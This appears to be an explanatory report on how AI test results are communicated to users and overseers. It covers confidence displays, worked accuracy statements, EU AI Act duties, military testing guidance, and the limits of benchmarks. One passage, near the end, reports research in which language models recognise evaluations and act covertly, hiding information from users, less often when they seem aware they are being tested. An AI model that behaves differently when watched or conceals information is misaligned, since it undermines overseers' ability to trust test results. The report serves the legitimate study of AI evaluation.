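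Showing users deliberately wrong confidence scores may sometimes help them. Fregosi and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou in which making an AI seem more confident than it was sometimes improved people's decisions. This could work when people give AI too little weight. For example, the fact-checkers in the study by Agarwal and colleagues gave the AI a log-odds weight of 0.8 instead of 1, so a developer would have to display 85% to make them respond as an ideal reasoner would to 80%.

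The same trick would require displaying 99.5% to the radiologists, who gave the AI a weight of only 0.26. Anyone who took that figure literally would think the system was almost never wrong, when it would be wrong one time in five. Developers rarely know how much weight each user will give a score, and users who discovered the exaggeration would have good reason to discount later scores. Exaggerated scores may improve average decisions in an experiment, but they are a poor way to inform people about a real system.

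### Rewriting "extensive testing"

A more useful version of Horowitz and Kahn's sentence about extensive testing might look like this. All its details and numbers are invented.

> A national aviation laboratory that had no part in building this system tested it on 1,200 new photographs, half showing friendly aircraft and half enemy aircraft. In clear weather (800 photographs), the system labelled 6 in 100 friendly aircraft "enemy" and 10 in 100 enemy aircraft "friendly". In cloud (400 photographs), it labelled 22 in 100 friendly aircraft "enemy" and 30 in 100 enemy aircraft "friendly". Trained observers working alone mislabelled 15 in 100 of the same photographs in clear weather and 18 in 100 in cloud. Nobody has tested the system at night or on damaged aircraft.

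Overall, the system is right on 86% of these photographs and the observers on 84%. An observer who knew only those totals, and had no other way to tell good advice from bad, would do best to always follow the system. The full statement leads to a better policy. In clear weather, the system is right 92% of the time and observers 85%, but in cloud the system is right only 74% of the time and observers 82%. An observer who followed the system in clear weather and kept her own answer in cloud would be right on about 89% of the photographs.

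The two error rates matter when enemy aircraft are rarer than they were in the test. If only 5 aircraft in 100 are hostile, then in clear weather the system will correctly label 4.5 of them "enemy", on average, but will also give that label to 5.7 of the 95 friendly ones. An "enemy" label would be right only 44% of the time, even though the system is more than 90% accurate. Few users will do this calculation while looking at an aircraft, so if the real proportion of hostile aircraft is known, whoever writes the statement should do it for them.

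Readers can judge how precise the figures are from the number of photographs. With 400 photographs taken in cloud, the system's true error rate there could plausibly be between about 22% and 30%. With 40, the margin of error would be about three times as wide, and the result would be a weak basis for choosing between the system and an observer.

Where and when people see the information probably matters too. Participants in the income experiment saw a figure beside each recommendation, whereas those in Peters and Scharlau's experiment saw the warning only at the start. When a picture is cloudy, an observer could therefore see only the relevant line: "In cloud, this system gets 26 in 100 wrong. Observers get 18 in 100 wrong."

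The parts of the statement do not all have the same support.

| Part of the statement | Evidence that it helps |
|---|---|
| Who did the test | Indirect, from the study of trust seals by Wischnewski and colleagues, which did not measure reliance |
| Number of cases | Reasoning only, from how much a test result should change a belief |
| Accuracy | Experimental. Erlei and colleagues found that it helped people choose between systems, but Behzad and colleagues found no clear gain in decisions from an overall figure |
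| Accuracy by condition | Some experimental support from Behzad and colleagues, for a figure shown beside each recommendation |
| Error rate by type | Reasoning only |
| How people do unaided | Reasoning, with indirect support from experiments in which people overrated themselves |
| Where nobody has tested the system | Mostly reasoning. Ventura and colleagues found no loss of trust from disclosing a different kind of limitation, but did not measure reliance |

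The comparison with unaided observers is the least certain to work as intended. People who overrate themselves may read that observers get 18 in 100 wrong and assume they are better than average. A practice session that showed each user her own error rate would be harder to dismiss, although it would need far more pictures than the five in Horowitz and Kahn's experiment.

None of these experiments tested a complete statement of this kind. A direct test would give one group the original sentence and another the full statement, and use a system whose accuracy matched the figures in the statement. If the statement worked, the second group would follow the system more than the first in clear weather and less in cloud. If the second group followed it more in both, the statement would only have made the system sound better.

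## What users are told about testing, and how much it is worth

Most people who take advice from an AI system are given less information than that statement about aircraft in cloud contains. The law often requires the better information to go to the organisation that bought the system rather than to the person reading its advice.

### What reaches users now

Professional products usually come with instructions for use, which may include an accuracy figure. Developers of large language models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, publish *system cards*, documents describing the tests they ran on a model before release. Much of a system card covers dangers, such as whether the model could help someone break into a computer network. Users can rarely learn from a system card how often a chatbot is right about tax law.

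Benchmark scores reach more people because companies advertise them. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a rule for scoring the answers, so its score is a stated accuracy for those problems, not for the user's own. Scores also lose their value quickly. Kahn (2025) observes in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* that companies are making benchmarks obsolete faster than anyone can devise better ones.

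In the armed forces, test reports generally go to the people who buy and approve equipment. Operators learn about a system's limits mainly through training.

### Duties in the European Union's AI Act

The AI Act's main information duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, education and credit assessment. If a bank buys a system that advises its loan officers, the company that developed the system is the *provider* under the Act, and the bank is the *deployer*.

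Article 13 of the Act (European Commission edition) requires the provider to give the bank instructions for use. These must include the level of accuracy established in testing, the metric used, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could change that level. When appropriate, they must also cover performance for particular groups of people. Article 15 repeats the duty to declare accuracy and requires the level to be "appropriate", but sets no minimum. A single minimum would be hard to set because the Act covers so many techniques and uses. CERRE's *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act* (2025), an issue paper from a Brussels think tank, describes this breadth as a central challenge.

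The choice of metric can change which system looks better. Suppose that 950 of 1,000 loan applicants will repay. A system that predicts repayment for everyone is 95% accurate but catches no defaulters. Another system catches 35 of the 50 defaulters but wrongly flags 60 applicants who would have repaid. It is only 92.5% accurate, yet most banks would find it more useful. Recital 74 of the Act urges providers to communicate performance clearly and without misleading statements, but because it only urges this, they have a lot of discretion.

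Article 13 also does not mention how well people do the task without the system. The bank will therefore learn the system's accuracy but will have to measure its officers' unaided accuracy itself. It needs both to decide when officers should follow the system's advice.

The Act treats the people around this system differently.

| Person | What the Act provides for them to know |
|---|---|
| The bank's managers | Tested accuracy, the metric, and what could change the result |
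| The loan officer | Enough to understand the system's limits and stay aware of automation bias |
| The applicant | That the bank uses the system and, after some harmful decisions, what part it played |
| Someone asking a chatbot about loans at home | Nothing about accuracy under these articles |

The loan officer's entitlement comes from Article 14, on human oversight, which also requires that overseers be able to disregard or reverse the system's output. Article 26 requires the bank to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, but does not expressly require it to show them the accuracy figures. Arguably, nobody can understand a system's limits without those figures.

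Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making* sets out applicants' right to ask the bank to explain the system's role in a decision that significantly harms them. That right concerns the individual decision, and the article does not mention test results. The scheme does not cover private users, because the Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended Act).

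The high-risk rules do not apply yet. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The Annex III date was originally 2 August 2026, and the National Law Review reports that the law postponing it entered into force on 27 July 2026.

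The same amendments softened a general duty to train staff. Providers and deployers previously had to do their best to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy. They must now take measures to support the development of AI literacy, but do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level.

### A duty to make people aware of automation bias

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act names. Article 14 makes the provider responsible for enabling overseers to "remain aware" of it. But the bias arises at the bank, which controls the officers' workload, training and accountability. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that courts could read a similar duty for deployers into Article 26, although that article does not mention the bias.

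They also see a considerable risk that providers will treat the duty as a requirement to display a notice. The experiments on general warnings suggest that a notice would achieve little.

A provider might also make its system seem less reliable than it is, so that overseers reject advice more readily. Laux and Ruschemeier think the Act could encourage this because it mentions over-reliance but not under-reliance. The bank and its applicants would be worse off when officers rejected good advice.

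Enforcing the duty will be difficult, because proving a bias usually requires evidence from many decisions. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts, who could examine the information the officers received and the times of their decisions. For example, if an officer accepted every recommendation within two seconds, that would suggest the officer was not checking them.

Some systems will escape these duties because their providers judge them not to be high-risk. The Act allows this for certain systems that are not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper review. Laux and Ruschemeier note that people may over-rely even on a system that is only meant to support them. The provider's judgement therefore depends on how people will behave, which the provider may never have tested.

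### Military training and "justified confidence"

The AI Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military purposes, so it would not apply to an air force's aircraft identification system. The closest international text, the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, is not legally binding, as MeriTalk's *State Dept Offers Best Practices for International Military Use of AI* reported when the United States launched it. By November 2023, 47 states had endorsed it, according to Vergun's *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries* (2023).

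The Declaration commits states to training everyone who uses a military AI system or approves its use. The training should teach them enough about the system's capabilities and limitations to make judgements suited to the context and to reduce the risk of automation bias. This commitment addresses the person receiving advice more directly than Article 13 does but, like the AI Act, it does not mention people who reject good advice.

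The Declaration also calls for rigorous testing within a system's "well-defined uses" and throughout its life. Users can apply the results sensibly only if they know what those uses are. If a system was tested only in daylight, a user who is told just that it passed may rely on it at night.

*Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities* (2024), a presentation from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, describes the office's aim in testing as "justified confidence" that AI systems meet requirements and support the mission. It lists soldiers, commanders, buyers, regulators, taxpayers and allies among those who should have this confidence.

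A belief that a system was tested properly is justified only if there are good grounds for it. Even a system that meets its requirements can be less accurate than the person it advises, so its advice may not be worth following.

The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), part of a report for the US Air Force, links justified confidence to gaining users' "buy-in", which is a good outcome only where the tests support it.

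More detailed American guidance is recent. The US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets procedures for *operational testing* of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, which examines equipment in realistic conditions with typical military users. The department also published two guidebooks on *developmental testing*, which engineers do while developing a system: the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) and the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025). Jordan and Sparrow (2025) explain in *Early and Developmental Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems* that manuals set out what the department requires and guidebooks add detail.

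All this guidance is for the people who run tests. *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, from the US Department of Defense's own testing office, describes methods for assessing AI as still emerging and comprehensive testing as challenging for many AI components.

### When a test result should count for less

A test result deserves less weight when it may be a poor guide to the advice a user will receive. This can happen in several ways, even if the testers were honest.

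The tested task may differ from the one the user needs done. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) recount in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* how Tesla's president tried the company's Autopilot driving system in 2016 and praised its seemingly flawless performance. Within weeks, a driver died in the first fatal American accident involving Autopilot. The system had failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky, and the driver, who was watching a film, had ignored several alerts. Even many perfect drives are little evidence that a system can detect a white trailer against a bright sky if none of them included one.

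Smaller differences can matter too. In *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems*, Singh and Szajnfarber (2025) simulated a vehicle crossing a minefield. A drone filmed the road ahead, a human or an AI judged whether it was clear, and one of them chose the route. They compared several ways of dividing the work between the human and the AI. When they enlarged the map but kept the density of mines the same, the relative performance of some arrangements changed a great deal. The best arrangement on a small map might therefore be a poor choice for a large one.

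The test itself may be faulty. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real programming problems that developers have often used to advertise their models. In February 2026 OpenAI released an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, described by Epoch AI (2026) in *SWE-bench Verified*. At least 59.4% of those problems (about 82, or 16% of the whole benchmark) had flawed checks that rejected correct solutions.

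The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, which would raise their scores. The bad checks lower scores, and both effects vary in size between models, so a reader cannot correct the scores just by adding a few points.

A result can also depend on the software around the model. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by the ARC Prize Foundation in September 2026, reports two scores for the model on a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which humans can solve. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard *harness*, the software that connects a model to the puzzles, and 99.9% with another harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view during a long task.

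Both scores are correct. The first is better for comparing Astra with other models, because they can all use the same harness. The second shows what Astra can do with OpenAI's additional software. A user who reads "99.9%" in an advertisement needs to know whether her product includes that software. Even if it does, the score measures performance on puzzles rather than on her own work.

A model may behave differently in tests if it can tell them from ordinary use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models to distinguish records of tests from records of ordinary use. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 and humans scored 0.92, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

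In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3 model not to act covertly, for example by hiding relevant information from its user. Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% of tests. But the researchers also found causal evidence that models act covertly less often when their reasoning shows awareness of a test, so some of the improvement might disappear in ordinary use.

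This problem mainly affects tests of how language models behave. A simple image classifier cannot recognise a test, and recognising one would not by itself make a model better at identifying aircraft. For someone taking a chatbot's advice, an honesty score is therefore harder to interpret than a score for factual accuracy.

### Testing people and systems together

Even a valid test of an AI system does not show how well people will decide with its help. Suppose a system is right on 850 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions and its users, working alone, are right on 800. Both are right on 690. Only the system is right on another 160, and only the users are right on another 110.

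If users keep every answer the system agrees with, their final accuracy depends on how they settle the 270 disagreements. It can range from 69%, if they always choose wrongly, to 96%, if they always choose correctly. In general, if *a* is the system's accuracy, *s* is the users' accuracy and *b* is the share of questions both get right, final accuracy can lie anywhere from *b* to *a* + *s* − *b*. Testing the system and the users separately cannot narrow this range.

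If the prediction by Agarwal and colleagues is right, testing a model such as GPT-5.6 Sol by itself would overstate how accurate people would be with its help.

The minefield simulation supports the same point with a longer task. Singh and Szajnfarber kept the AI's technical performance constant and varied only how the human took part, yet the results changed significantly. Results for the mixed arrangements did not simply fall between those for a human alone and an AI alone. They conclude that tests should cover the whole arrangement of people and AI.

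The simulated humans followed simple rules, however. In one arrangement, the human became more willing to accept the AI's judgement after each correct decision and less willing after the vehicle hit a mine. Real operators might react more strongly, or hardly at all. The simulation shows that the division of work can matter, but finding the best division would require an experiment with people.

A joint test for the bank could randomly assign loan officers to judge the same past applications with or without the system. It would compare the accuracy of officers alone, the system alone, and officers with the system. It should also record how often officers followed wrong advice and rejected right advice, and how long they took. If officers with the system did worse than the system alone, the bank could look for the cause in the display, the training or the officers' view of their own skill.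 If they did worse than officers without it, the bank should not introduce the system in that form.

A joint test should also match how people will work. If the bank plans to show officers the recommendation first, the test should do the same. Most experiments instead ask people for their own answer first.

Rare errors are harder to study because an officer who judges 40 applications with a system that is right 95% of the time will see only two wrong recommendations, on average. Testers could add more errors to learn how officers handle them, but officers who notice may become more suspicious than they would be of the real system. Testing many officers at the natural error rate avoids this problem but costs more.

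A result from one organisation may not hold in another. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita compare the US Army's Patriot missile system with the Navy's Aegis combat system. They say Army practice was biased towards the automation and Navy practice towards the human, and that both biases contributed to accidents. They conclude that organisations can use the same technology in very different ways depending on their training, procedures and doctrine. A joint test with Navy crews could therefore poorly predict how Army crews would use the same software.

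Some joint tests also lack an agreed right answer. A bank learns whether the applicants it approved repaid their loans, but not whether those it refused would have. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring system whose provider considers it fair if women's selection rate is at least 80% of men's. If the system selects three of ten women and four of ten men, the ratio is 75%, below the provider's standard. An overseer may still consider the choices fair, since selecting one more woman would have removed the gap. Whether the overseer made an error depends on whose standard the testers use.

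### Tests that go out of date

The main objection to joint testing is that it takes too long. Recruiting loan officers, collecting their decisions and analysing the results could take months, and the developer might replace the model before the bank has read the report. Users also change as they gain experience or hear about errors. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that testing every oversight arrangement for automation bias might be the "gold standard", but expect European lawmakers to be reluctant to require something so costly.

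One option is to test a system repeatedly instead of once. Pomales and Charnetzki (2025), in *Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems*, recommend that the US military treat testing as a process that begins at the start of a system's life. The Declaration similarly calls for monitoring military systems that continue to learn, to check that their critical safety features have not deteriorated. A system could undergo a full joint test before it enters service and smaller checks after each update.

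Those checks don't need to be large if they only need to catch a serious decline. Suppose an update lowers a system's accuracy from 90% to 80%. On 200 new cases with known answers, the updated system would get about 160 right. A system that was still 90% accurate would get about 180 right, and would almost never get as few as 160. A check on 20 cases would be far less useful, because 16 correct answers would not be surprising from either version.

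Testers can also reuse what they have learned about people, as Agarwal and colleagues did for Sol. This is quicker than recruiting new participants for every model, but testers should occasionally check the resulting predictions with a new group.

Continuous monitoring is easiest when users soon learn which advice was right. The AI Act will require deployers to monitor high-risk systems and to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. A bank could use those logs to see how often loan officers overrode the system. But a loan may take years to go bad, so the bank could see officers following more advice long before it knew whether they were right to do so.

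New information also has to reach the person who relies on the system. In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million cars because the controls on its Autosteer function might not prevent misuse. It sent a software update with additional alerts and checks. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita report that drivers received no training, only a written summary they did not have to read. In April 2024, American safety regulators opened an investigation into the update.
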